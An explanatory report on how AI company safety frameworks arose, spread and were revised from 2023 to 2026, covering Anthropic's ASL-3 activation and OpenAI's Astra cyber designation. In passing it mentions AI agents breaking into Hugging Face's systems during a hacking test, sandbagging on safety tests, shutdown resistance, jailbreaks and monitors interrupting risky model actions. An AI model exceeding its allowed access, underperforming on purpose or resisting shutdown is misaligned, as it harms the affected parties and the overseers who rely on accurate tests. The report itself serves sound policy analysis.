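# AI company safety frameworks, September 2023 to 2025: how they spread, worked and were revised

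## Where the frameworks came from and how they spread

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI company explains how it tests its most capable models for severe risks and how it will respond to the results. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one in September 2023. By early 2025, twelve companies had at least a draft, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The companies adopted the practice voluntarily, but the European Union and California have since included parts of it in their rules.

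Frameworks cover frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level of their time. Developers cannot reliably predict what such a model will be able to do, so they run capability evaluations, which test whether it has a particular dangerous ability. These tests are informative only if the testers try hard to bring out the most the model can do, which is called elicitation. The company also sets a capability threshold in advance, which is the level of a dangerous ability at which it will require stronger safeguards. Each threshold comes with an if-then commitment: if a model shows the stated ability, the stated safeguards must be in place or work must stop. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes such commitments as a key part of the frameworks.

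METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) works through the usual example, a model that could help someone build a bioweapon. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, was called ARC Evals until December 2023. Someone with enough training in biology could probably build a dangerous weapon already, but a future model could supply that expertise to people who lack it, for instance by walking them through laboratory protocols. A developer might therefore commit to test its models for this ability and, if a model has it, to prevent both misuse and theft. To prevent misuse, the model must refuse to help or the company must monitor and restrict its use. Security must also be strong enough to stop anyone from stealing the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief could run the model without the restrictions. A developer that cannot prevent misuse must hold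 the model back, even from its own staff. One that cannot protect the weights must secure them as well as it can and build no more models with the same ability until its security improves. If the tests never find the ability, the commitment requires little of the company beyond the testing.

### METR's proposal and Anthropic's first policy

METR set out the general idea on 26 September 2023 and called it a Responsible Scaling Policy. "Scaling" here means making models more capable by any route, including better tools and fine-tuning as well as larger training runs. In such a policy a developer specifies what level of AI capabilities it can handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to go on deploying or scaling until those protections improve. METR wanted every policy to have five components:

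- Limits: which observations about dangerous capabilities would indicate that further scaling is unsafe, or might well be.
- Protections: which of the developer's current safeguards are necessary to contain catastrophic risks.
- Evaluation: the procedures for catching early warning signs promptly.
- Response: whether the developer is prepared to pause if a model passes the limits and protections cannot improve quickly enough.
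- Accountability: how outsiders can verify that the company keeps its commitments, criticise them, and see that it does not change them in a rushed or opaque way.

METR intended the proposal to appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought it too early to worry. A company following such a policy would stop if dangerous capabilities appeared and continue if they did not, so the two groups would not have to agree about future risk first. METR noted that this works only if the evaluations are accurate enough. It also acknowledged that the science was very new, and that nobody could be sure of building tests that catch early warnings without constant false alarms. For the most extreme capabilities, such as automating AI research, METR suggested that a policy might commit the developer to an indefinite pause.

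METR hoped that more than one developer would adopt a reasonably strong policy within a few months. Outsiders would then compare and stress-test the policies, and regulators could eventually draw on the companies' experience and hire the people who had gained it.

A week earlier, on 19 September 2023, Anthropic (2023) announced its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) and credited ARC Evals with originating the approach. METR credited the researcher Paul Christiano with much of the intellectual content. The RSP defines AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that grow stricter with a model's potential for catastrophe. ASL-1 is for systems with no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a chess program. ASL-2 is for models with early signs of dangerous abilities, and Anthropic placed its own models there at the time. ASL-3 is for models that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse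 beyond what search engines or textbooks allow, or that show low-level autonomy. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above to be defined later.

Anthropic acknowledged that the scheme would require it to pause training temporarily if its models advanced faster than its safety procedures. It also assured customers that their current use of Claude would not change. Anthropic hoped for a "race to the top", in which rivals adopted the same standard and competed to solve the safety problems they had to overcome before building their next models.

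Christiano assessed Anthropic's policy favourably, but with reservations, in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023). He praised the company for naming concrete test results that would trigger ASL-3 and for stating a security goal plainly. But he called the evaluations "extremely rough and preliminary", wanted audits that would give outsiders confidence in the company's security, and would have preferred independent oversight of changes to the policy over approval by Anthropic's board.

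### The debate of autumn 2023

The proposal came during a debate over whether to pause AI development altogether. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, had called for a six-month pause in an open letter that spring. Evan Hubinger (2023), an Anthropic researcher who disclosed that he had helped draft its RSP, argued in *RSPs are pauses done right* that the pause campaign lacked a concrete policy to ask for. He reasoned that anyone who wants a pause rather than a permanent stop must have some condition in mind for ending it, and that this condition can be written into a scaling policy. He also argued that companies and governments would accept limits on future models more readily than limits on present ones, because they would be giving up potential value rather than existing revenue. Once several companies had signed up, governments could make the rules mandatory for the rest.

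In the comments under Hubinger's post, a supporter of the pause letter argued that a company that pauses "until" it believes its model is safe would still face competitive pressure not to pause at all and to resume quickly. The commenter also objected to the presumption that a pause would be temporary, since it might turn out that nobody knows how to make the next generation of systems safe. The commenter wanted the developer to bear the burden of proof and an outside body to decide whether the developer had met it.

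Simeon Campos, who worked on AI standards in European and international bodies, made a different criticism. In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, published on 25 October, Campos (2023) argued that other dangerous industries already know how to manage risk and that the new policies left out the core of it. A nuclear regulator starts by deciding how much risk is acceptable. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, requires reactor designs to meet a theoretical core damage frequency of one in 10,000 years. Anthropic's policy called it "unlikely" that a model could survive on its own in the real world, but didn't indicate whether that meant one in ten or one in a thousand. If a model did survive, nobody could tell whether the risk had been managed badly or the company had been unlucky.

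In Campos's view, the same gap made the capability thresholds arbitrary. ARC Evals had proposed a threshold at the point where a model could bring most people with a life sciences degree up to the level of a specialist in bioweapons development. Campos asked why the threshold was "most" and whether 10 percent would be acceptable. He also objected that the policies contained no systematic search for risks not already identified, and that METR's proposal allowed a company to keep scaling if it judged its rivals more dangerous. He wanted the policies renamed "Voluntary Safety Commitments", with a notice that nobody could show they were sufficient.

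Numbers of the kind Campos asked for were hard to get. His own estimates put the annual probability of extinction from an ASL-3 system above 1 percent and as high as 5 percent, but they came from forecasters and safety researchers he had asked informally, so they are weak evidence. Campos argued that nuclear engineers in the 1970s also lacked failure data and learned to quantify risk by attempting it. One reader, replying to Campos, conceded that the existing policies were insufficient but said the real disagreement was over whether adopting them would make later regulation easier or harder. Campos expected companies to push for a weak version as law and policymakers to accept it, because it appeared to involve no trade-off between capabilities and safety. Christiano expected the policies to make regulation easier, and said he would have significant reservations about the whole idea if he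 thought they made it harder.

Holden Karnofsky, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, had spent months trying to get the policies adopted. He is married to Anthropic's president, and he disclosed that this gave him a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. In *We're Not Ready* (2023), posted on 27 October, he wrote that if everyone shared his views, there would be a global, regulation-backed pause on improving general AI capabilities and on building more of the most relevant hardware. He doubted that campaigning for a pause would achieve this. He thought it might instead lead to a ban in only some countries, or to a ban on large training runs while better algorithms and chips accumulated, followed by unusually fast progress once the ban ended. He saw scaling policies as a compromise that people with much lower estimates of the risk could also support, and he thought the most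 valuable thing to establish was agreement that some conditions would justify a pause. He added that regulation would be necessary and should end up stricter than anything companies imposed on themselves.

Campos objected that this "compromise" included only people less worried than Karnofsky and left out everyone more worried. Karnofsky accepted the description but thought that, given the state of opinion, compromising with those who wanted less caution was more likely to lead to progress.

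METR had by then changed its text. The September version, which survives in the forum post *ARC Evals responsible scaling practices* (2023), called the policies "one of the most promising paths forward" and a "pragmatic middle ground". On 26 October METR replaced the phrase "pragmatic middle ground" with "broad appeal". The new text said that widespread adoption of good policies would significantly reduce risk relative to business as usual, but that METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. METR also wrote that it did not intend them as a substitute for regulation "now or in the future". A footnote explained that readers had worried METR would seem to offer conditional pauses as a good replacement for an immediate global pause. METR therefore added the statement that voluntary commitments would not suffice as a concession to critics, and it later became a standard part of the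 case for the frameworks.

### From Bletchley Park to Seoul

Ahead of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British technology secretary asked leading developers to describe their safety policies in nine areas. The first was "responsible capability scaling", and the others included model evaluations, the security of model weights and labels for AI-generated material. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI published their answers on 27 October, according to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* (2023). A companion page, the UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), also links to an answer from Inflection, a smaller American developer.

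On the same day the government issued its own list of 42 good practices, one of which was to specify in advance at what level of dangerous capability a developer would slow down or pause. Fifteen researchers, including Ó hÉigeartaigh and Lannquist, then scored the six larger companies against the list in *AI safety policies* (2023), giving each practice two points if the company's published policy met it and one if it might. Anthropic scored 82 percent, Google DeepMind and Microsoft 75, OpenAI 74, Amazon 58 and Meta 48. The researchers called their review rapid, and it covered what companies wrote, not what they did. Their clearest finding was that only Anthropic had a published policy on capability scaling. OpenAI's was still in progress, Microsoft referred readers to OpenAI's, and Google DeepMind was preparing its own. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that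 has long warned of extinction from AI, was harsher. MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023) said of the companies' policies that "none are close to adequate", though some were importantly better than others.

OpenAI published its framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. The idea spread beyond the first three companies on 21 May 2024, when the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, G42, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute of Abu Dhabi, xAI and Zhipu.

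*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) closely follows the structure of METR's proposal. Each company agrees to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate mitigation, explain how it chose them, and give specific examples of intolerable situations. It must assess whether a model has breached a threshold and how close it has come. It should develop and deploy a model further only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. If no mitigation can keep the risk below the threshold, the company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Signatories also promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

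Under the agreement, each company sets its own thresholds but should seek input from "trusted actors", including home governments as appropriate. Companies may define the thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which they deploy a model. They may revise their approach if they explain the change publicly, and may withhold commercially sensitive details. The agreement sets no penalty for failing to comply. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the agreement in the government's announcement and said other regulatory measures would have to accompany it.

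### Who met the deadline

Four more companies joined on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened, bringing the number of signatories to twenty. The regulatory news service MLex (2025) identified the four as Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI.

Nine of the original sixteen had published a finished framework by the summit: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft and Amazon. Magic and Nvidia had also published theirs. The deadline seems to have prompted much of this publishing. More than half of the twelve frameworks that existed by late 2025 dated from that year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). A METR comparison from March 2025 already included all twelve, so most of them must have appeared in roughly the first three months of 2025.

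xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, met the date with a draft. xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025), dated 10 February, covered only future models "not currently in development", so it placed no limit on any version of the company's Grok model that then existed. Where the thresholds should have stood, the draft had placeholders. For a test of practical virology skills the entry read "X%", with 15 percent as an example. The company planned an updated version within three months. It missed that date too, as The Midas Project, a watchdog nonprofit, noticed and 512 Pixels' *xAI Has Failed to Publish Final Version of Its Safety Policy* (2025) relayed from TechCrunch. The finished xAI *Risk Management Framework* (2025) carries the date 20 August 2025, more than six months after the summit.

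Eight signatories had still not published a framework for severe risks when METR compiled its list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It lists nothing for 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, which METR did not count. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out that none of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework, but the eight also included companies from the United States, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates.

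As well as looking for missing documents, The Midas Project checked whether the existing ones contained everything the companies had promised. According to its 19 February press release, published by the Journal of Cyber Policy as *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), ten of the original sixteen signatories, including Meta and xAI, had failed on at least one component. Six received an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-.

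### What the twelve policies have in common

METR has compared the frameworks since August 2024. The first edition of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) covered three policies, all with capability thresholds and conditions for halting development. These features became less common as more companies adopted frameworks. The table gives the count from the December 2025 edition.

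| Element | Policies that include it (of 12) | Missing from |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, Nvidia |
| Security of model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 | – |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Full elicitation in evaluations | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |
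| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 | Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |
| Accountability | 12 | – |
| Process for updating the policy | 12 | – |

Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft have all nine elements. The elements that every company includes commit it to the least, since a company can promise safeguards, oversight and future updates without naming any circumstance in which it would stop. Only seven policies cover elicitation, which matters because a threshold offers little protection if a capable model can score below it when testers don't try hard to bring out its abilities.

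Cohere's count is low partly because its framework deals with different harms, such as malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs. METR notes that neither Cohere nor Nvidia focuses solely on catastrophic risk. Lacking a capability threshold also does not by itself breach the Seoul text, which allows companies to define thresholds in other ways.

METR's count records whether an element is present, not how strong it is. It includes xAI among the nine companies with capability thresholds, for example, although xAI's document describes thresholds that it "may utilize". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the content of the same twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, drawn largely from the practice of industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores were low, and the wording was often too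 vague for a reader to predict what a company would do or to determine afterwards whether it had kept its commitment. Campos, a co-author, had made much the same complaint about the first policies in 2023.

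## How a test result leads to safeguards or a halt

By the end of 2025, the three main companies had each revised their first framework. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was at version 2.2, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) at version 2, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), which covers Google DeepMind's models, at version 3.0. All three frameworks follow roughly the same sequence. The company works out how a model could contribute to a catastrophe, sets a capability threshold, tests the model, decides whether it has reached the threshold, and then adds safeguards or holds the model back.

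### From threat model to decision

A company decides what to test for using a threat model, which describes who might cause a harm, by what route, and which ability they lack that the AI would supply. OpenAI tracks an ability closely only if tests can measure it and the harm it could cause is plausible, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. In 2025 OpenAI tracked biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic set thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for automated AI research, but for cyberattacks it promised only continuing assessment. Google had critical capability levels (CCLs) in all these areas and an exploratory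 one for manipulating people's beliefs on a large scale.

Full testing is slow, so each company has a rule for when to do it. Anthropic first checks whether a model is "notably more capable" than the last one it tested in full. A model qualifies if its test performance has improved as much as a fourfold increase in training compute would predict, or if six months of better fine-tuning and elicitation have accumulated. OpenAI runs automated tests on every frontier model it plans to release and can follow them with "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or outside expert reviews. Google assesses each new frontier model for its first external release. It also sets an alert threshold meant to flag a model that might reach a CCL before the next assessment.

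Elicitation is meant to approximate what a determined attacker could get the model to do. An attacker might steal the weights or find a jailbreak, a prompting technique that gets around the model's refusals. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore test versions that seldom refuse, and all three companies equip the model with supporting software.

The texts differ most on what happens when the results are unclear. Anthropic must make the case that the model is far enough below the threshold, or act as though the model had crossed it. OpenAI has no such default. Its automated tests have preset scores that indicate a possible crossing, but it makes the final decision through "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. Google also acknowledges that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis.

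At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member in charge of the policy, make the decision together. Before releasing the model, they must share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic also consults on policy changes. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee appoints the group's members, makes the final decision and may act without the group. A committee of OpenAI's board oversees the process, and the board can reverse the decision. Google assigns the decision to "the appropriate governance function", which it doesn't identify.

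Once a model has crossed a threshold, the company must show that its safeguards are adequate. Anthropic and OpenAI record the evidence in a safeguards report. Google requires a safety case, a structured argument that the company has reduced the risk to an appropriate level. The company again judges its own work, this time on whether the protections would withstand a realistic attacker.

### One biological threshold in three wordings

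All three frameworks have a threshold for a model that makes biological weapons accessible to more people. They define it differently.

| | Anthropic, CBRN-3 | OpenAI, High | Google, CBRN uplift level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | People with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree | "Novices" with a basic relevant technical background | Actors with low to medium resources |
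| How much help | Significant help in making or obtaining CBRN weapons and using them | Meaningful help that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats | Enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" in reference scenarios |
| Compared with what | Online resources of 2023 | Tools available in 2021 | A world without generative AI |

Two companies with identical test results could reach different conclusions. Anthropic and OpenAI classify the people a model might help by their training, while Google classifies them by their resources. A model that helped only trained biologists with little money could therefore reach Google's level without reaching Anthropic's or OpenAI's. Google also measures expected harm, which depends on how many people would attempt an attack as well as on what the model can do.

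None of the texts quantifies "significant", "meaningful" or "severe scale". Anthropic admits it is uncertain how to choose a specific threshold and keeps a confidential list of the abilities that would concern it. Its main table describes help to make or obtain weapons "and" deploy them, but the appendix uses "or", which sets a much lower threshold.

The baselines are similar in that each is fixed at a point before current models. If a company instead compared every model with its predecessor, it might find only small increases each time and never conclude that a model had crossed the threshold. But a fixed baseline becomes harder to reconstruct every year, and Anthropic concedes that the comparison is difficult in practice. Google also considers current conditions at a later stage. When it judges whether its safeguards are sufficient, it may take into account that another company's public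 model offers the same ability with weaker protection.

### The activation of ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the ASL-3 Standard, the first time it had applied those safeguards to a model. It released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, under ASL-2 on the same day. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the two models reports the tests behind the decision.

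The central test was a controlled trial. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group had only basic internet resources, and the other groups also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Specialists from the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The control group averaged 25 percent, the Sonnet 4 group 42 percent and the Opus 4 group 63 percent. Anthropic calculates "uplift" by dividing the assisted score by the control score, which gave 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had reached 1.53.

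| Test | Line Anthropic had set | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | Acceptable up to 2.8×; significant added risk from 5× | 2.53× |
| Two long virology tasks | Below 50% rules the ability out; above 80% rules it in | 83% and 72% |
| Virology questions with images | Expert average of 22.1% | Above the line |
| Bioweapons knowledge | Better than experts on 27 of 33 questions | 17 of 33 |
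| Four sets of laboratory-skill questions | Human level on all four | Human level on three |
| Designing DNA that evades screening | Complete success for at least one pathogen | No complete success |

These results are mixed. In the planning trial, Opus 4's result of 2.53 was under the 2.8 line for acceptable risk, and every participant's plan contained critical failures. Anthropic still considered the result too close to the line to rule the ability out, which is reasonable given the small groups and a margin of 13 percentage points on each score. On the first virology task, the model passed the line meant to rule the ability in, though that score counts the best of five attempts. Deloitte's biosecurity staff, who questioned the models over three days, found substantially increased risk in some parts of the process and critical errors in others.

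The planning trial also could not measure an uplift above 4, below the fivefold mark, because the control group scored 25 percent and a perfect plan would score 100. The trial could therefore help clear a model but could not show by that measure that a model was dangerous.

Anthropic therefore acted without concluding that Opus 4 had crossed the CBRN-3 threshold. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that after Sonnet 3.7, the company had decided to apply ASL-3 safeguards to its next most advanced model even if the need was unproven. It wanted the safeguards ready before they became necessary, and it expected to improve them through use. Anthropic called the step precautionary and reserved the right to return to ASL-2. But its policy left it little choice once the tests had not shown that Opus 4 was far enough below the threshold. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3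 protections* acknowledges that the company must also upgrade when it has not yet determined this about a model.

Anthropic aimed the new deployment measures narrowly at universal jailbreaks, which work reliably across many questions, because someone building a weapon would need help over a long series of steps. Separate language models, called Constitutional Classifiers, now read what users send and what Claude produces, and block a small class of harmful material. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples of prohibited, borderline and clearly permissible conversations. It also set up slower monitoring after the fact, paid outsiders to report jailbreaks, and planned to fix each weakness within days or weeks. Vetted organisations with legitimate scientific needs could get exemptions.

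Anthropic described more than 100 security controls to protect the model weights. Two people must authorise access to the weights, and only approved software can run on staff computers. Anthropic also limits the flow of data out of secure systems. The weights are so large that the traffic from stealing them should attract attention. ASL-3 does not aim to stop state hackers who target Anthropic specifically. Eight days before the release, Anthropic changed the standard so that it also no longer aims to stop insiders with access to the systems that handle the weights.

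Anthropic reported that the new safeguards blocked every harmful answer when it reran its biology-related prompts. However, these were the company's own simple, single-question prompts, and the bug bounty and other adversarial testing had already found a few potentially effective jailbreaks. OpenAI took a comparable step in June 2025, announcing stronger safeguards and wider testing as its models approached the High level for biology, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

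### Why the tests stop giving answers

Most of the tests in the Opus 4 assessment were what Anthropic calls rule-out evaluations. A model that fails them is probably not dangerous. They are relatively cheap to run, but they lose their value once models start passing. Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten the expert average on the virology questions with images, so a higher score from Opus 4 was weak evidence of how dangerous it was. The same thing happened outside biology, with a programming task from METR. Anthropic accepted success in at most 20 percent of trials as evidence that a model lacked a certain level of autonomy. Opus 4 succeeded in 15 of 46, about a third, and Anthropic retired the task as a rule-out test.

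A low score may understate what a model can do, because better elicitation might have raised it. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use, because tools and prompting methods keep improving after the test. It also lists as a research subject "sandbagging", in which a model performs worse in a safety test than it would under real conditions. Elicitation can also have unpredictable effects. On the first virology task in the Opus 4 tests, the versions with safety training scored higher than the versions without it, although testers remove that training to bring out more ability. Because results varied in this way, Anthropic gave its decision-makers a report with the scores of every version it had tested.

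Even a well-elicited score measures only a proxy for the real danger. Writing a plan is much easier than carrying it out in a laboratory, and Anthropic said it was unsure how far the uplift it measured would carry over to the real world. The experts it surveyed disagreed about how much hands-on skill matters. Trials in which people do the laboratory work would be better evidence, but they take so long that developers have released stronger models by the time the results arrive.

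When Anthropic (2026) introduced version 3.0 of its policy that February, it called the result a "zone of ambiguity". Once a model passes the quick tests, the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but those tests do not establish that it is high. If-then commitments assume that a test can establish whether a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic's rule of treating a model as over the threshold when in doubt avoids this problem for safeguards, because a company can add classifiers at moderate cost and remove them later, whereas stopping development on the same uncertain evidence is far more expensive.

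### What the texts require in a halt

Under Anthropic's policy, if a model needs ASL-3 safeguards that are not ready, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer may approve interim measures that give the same assurance. If that is impossible, Anthropic must withdraw the model from use and replace it with a weaker one, or delete the weights if the problem is security. It must also pause the training of any model at least as capable until the ASL-3 Security Standard is in place. Anthropic expected to need the stronger restrictions only rarely.

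Google's framework does not explicitly require a halt. Readers have to infer the condition for one from its rules on acceptable risk, which let Google continue developing a model that has reached a CCL if the model's weights have the recommended security or if Google judges the existing security adequate. METR counts this rule among the conditions for halting development, but the second option leaves a great deal to Google's discretion.

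OpenAI's framework states these consequences most directly. A model at High needs adequate safeguards before release, but its development may continue under suitable security. At Critical, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The 2025 text described illustrative safeguards for High but none for Critical. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical.

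### OpenAI's Astra model

That expectation failed on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity in Astra, a model it had not yet released. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets from a general instruction.

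OpenAI paused only the internal activities on Astra that fell short of new security requirements, which included isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection of the weights. Work that met the requirements could continue, with monitors reading the model's reasoning and interrupting risky actions. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said that the framework required the slowdown and that this was possibly the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risk.

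Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a broader interruption. The company had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run and many other Astra workloads were still on hold, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued.

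It is hard to say how much of this the framework caused. OpenAI had a second reason to stop, because its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking test. Astra was not involved. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company paused training for two weeks after that incident to secure the training infrastructure. However, Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the company had told journalists the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Fortune also wrote that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at Critical, and that this pause was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety.

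On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. In expert-led tests the model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer running it. OpenAI had already restarted the large training run on 28 August, four days before announcing the designation, and was holding back only some smaller experimental runs.

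In the same announcement, OpenAI said Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release. The model refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and automatic monitors could stop unauthorised actions. OpenAI would at first open advanced security work only to a small group of testers, and later to more defenders through an access programme. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) attributed the restriction to concerns about hacking. OpenAI released the model that autumn as GPT-6 Astra.

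OpenAI did not fully "halt further development" in the literal sense, since some training and testing of Astra continued throughout. It has two possible defences. First, until shortly before 1 September it had found only that Astra might be Critical, and its framework, unlike Anthropic's, does not treat a model that might have crossed a threshold as if it had. Second, the framework requires a halt only until OpenAI has "specified" adequate safeguards, and does not oblige it to publish them. In its September announcement, OpenAI did say that a Critical model needs protection against malicious users and against unauthorised actions by the model itself, both during development and after release. But it described what it had done for Astra without pointing to a general Critical standard that outsiders could use to check the work. OpenAI settled the requirements when it already had the model and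 a reason to release it, which setting thresholds in advance was supposed to prevent. The delay was nevertheless real, and OpenAI reported that its research suffered greatly. Its new monitoring used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

OpenAI also announced on 18 August that it would revise the framework. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) took this as an admission that the framework was outdated and that OpenAI was rewriting all of it. OpenAI had promised only an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the current text. The Frontier Governance Framework that OpenAI (2026) published in May is a separate document that explains how the company complies with Californian and European rules. When OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on 1 September, it still used the April 2025 threshold, and it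 is unclear whether the promised revision has appeared since.

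## What the companies changed when they revised their frameworks

The framework OpenAI applied to Astra was already its second, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind had rewritten theirs more than once. The companies extended their frameworks to new risks and added more reporting, and also removed several of their most specific promises.

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0 | October 2024 | Longer gap between full tests; threshold for automated AI research; clause on less careful rivals |
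| Google 2 | February 2025 | Recommended security level for each threshold; deceptive alignment |
| Anthropic 2.1 | March 2025 | No more promise to define the next level's tests in advance; new upper thresholds |
| OpenAI 2 | April 2025 | Persuasion dropped; research categories; less testing of fine-tuned models; clause on rivals |
| Anthropic 2.2 | May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
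| Google 3 | September 2025 | Harmful manipulation; resistance to shutdown |
| Anthropic 3.0 | February 2026 | No unilateral commitment to pause; risk reports and a safety roadmap |

### Anthropic's promises up to 2025

In version 1.0, Anthropic backed its commitment to pause with a promise to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It also promised to define ASL-4 and write down how to test for it before training any ASL-3 model. The company would then always have a next limit in place without having to specify every level at the start.

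Anthropic dropped the second promise in two steps. In version 2.0, it wrote that it was still working on the thresholds for ASL-4, and promised to check a model against them before deploying it. The original deadline had been before training, but Anthropic did not list this change in the changelog. In version 2.1, it openly gave up the commitment, arguing that dangerous abilities do not naturally come in discrete levels and that the rule would add "unnecessary complexity". It promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

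Version 2.1 supplied part of what Anthropic had originally promised. It added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states, and it split the threshold for AI research in two. Anthropic had therefore named some of the next dangerous abilities before it activated ASL-3 that May. But *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), a comparison by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, points out that the company never clearly defined the ASL-4 safeguards.

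Version 2.0 also changed how Anthropic tested its models. The first policy relied on tests fixed in advance, which were meant to trigger while a model would still need about six times more effective compute (a measure combining computing power with better methods) to become dangerous. Anthropic would test at every fourfold increase, so this buffer should have given it time to stop. In 2024 Anthropic concluded that the science of evaluation could not establish so precise a buffer, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. It replaced the fixed tests with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough below the threshold. This put the burden of proof on the company but left outsiders without a preset score to judge it by.

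Anthropic stopped using a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as a trigger for ASL-3 safeguards, because it no longer thought the modest level it had originally specified justified them. If a model reached a similar level, Anthropic would now run further tests and speed up its preparations.

With the new version, Anthropic published a review of its first year and disclosed four shortfalls:

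- It had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.
- It had replaced the placeholder tasks in its autonomy test without updating the policy, which one reading of an ambiguous passage required.
- Some evaluations lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
- In one domain, it had not designed the evaluations to establish the sixfold buffer.

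Anthropic judged that none of these had posed more than minimal risk. It responded to the third by tracking gaps in elicitation systematically. For the other three, it changed the policy by lengthening the three-month interval to six, resolving the ambiguity and removing the buffer. It explained the longer interval by saying that short deadlines had led teams to run frequent tests at the expense of better ones, which is plausible. Few companies volunteer such a list, but a company that writes, interprets and amends its own rules can turn a breach into compliance by changing the rule.

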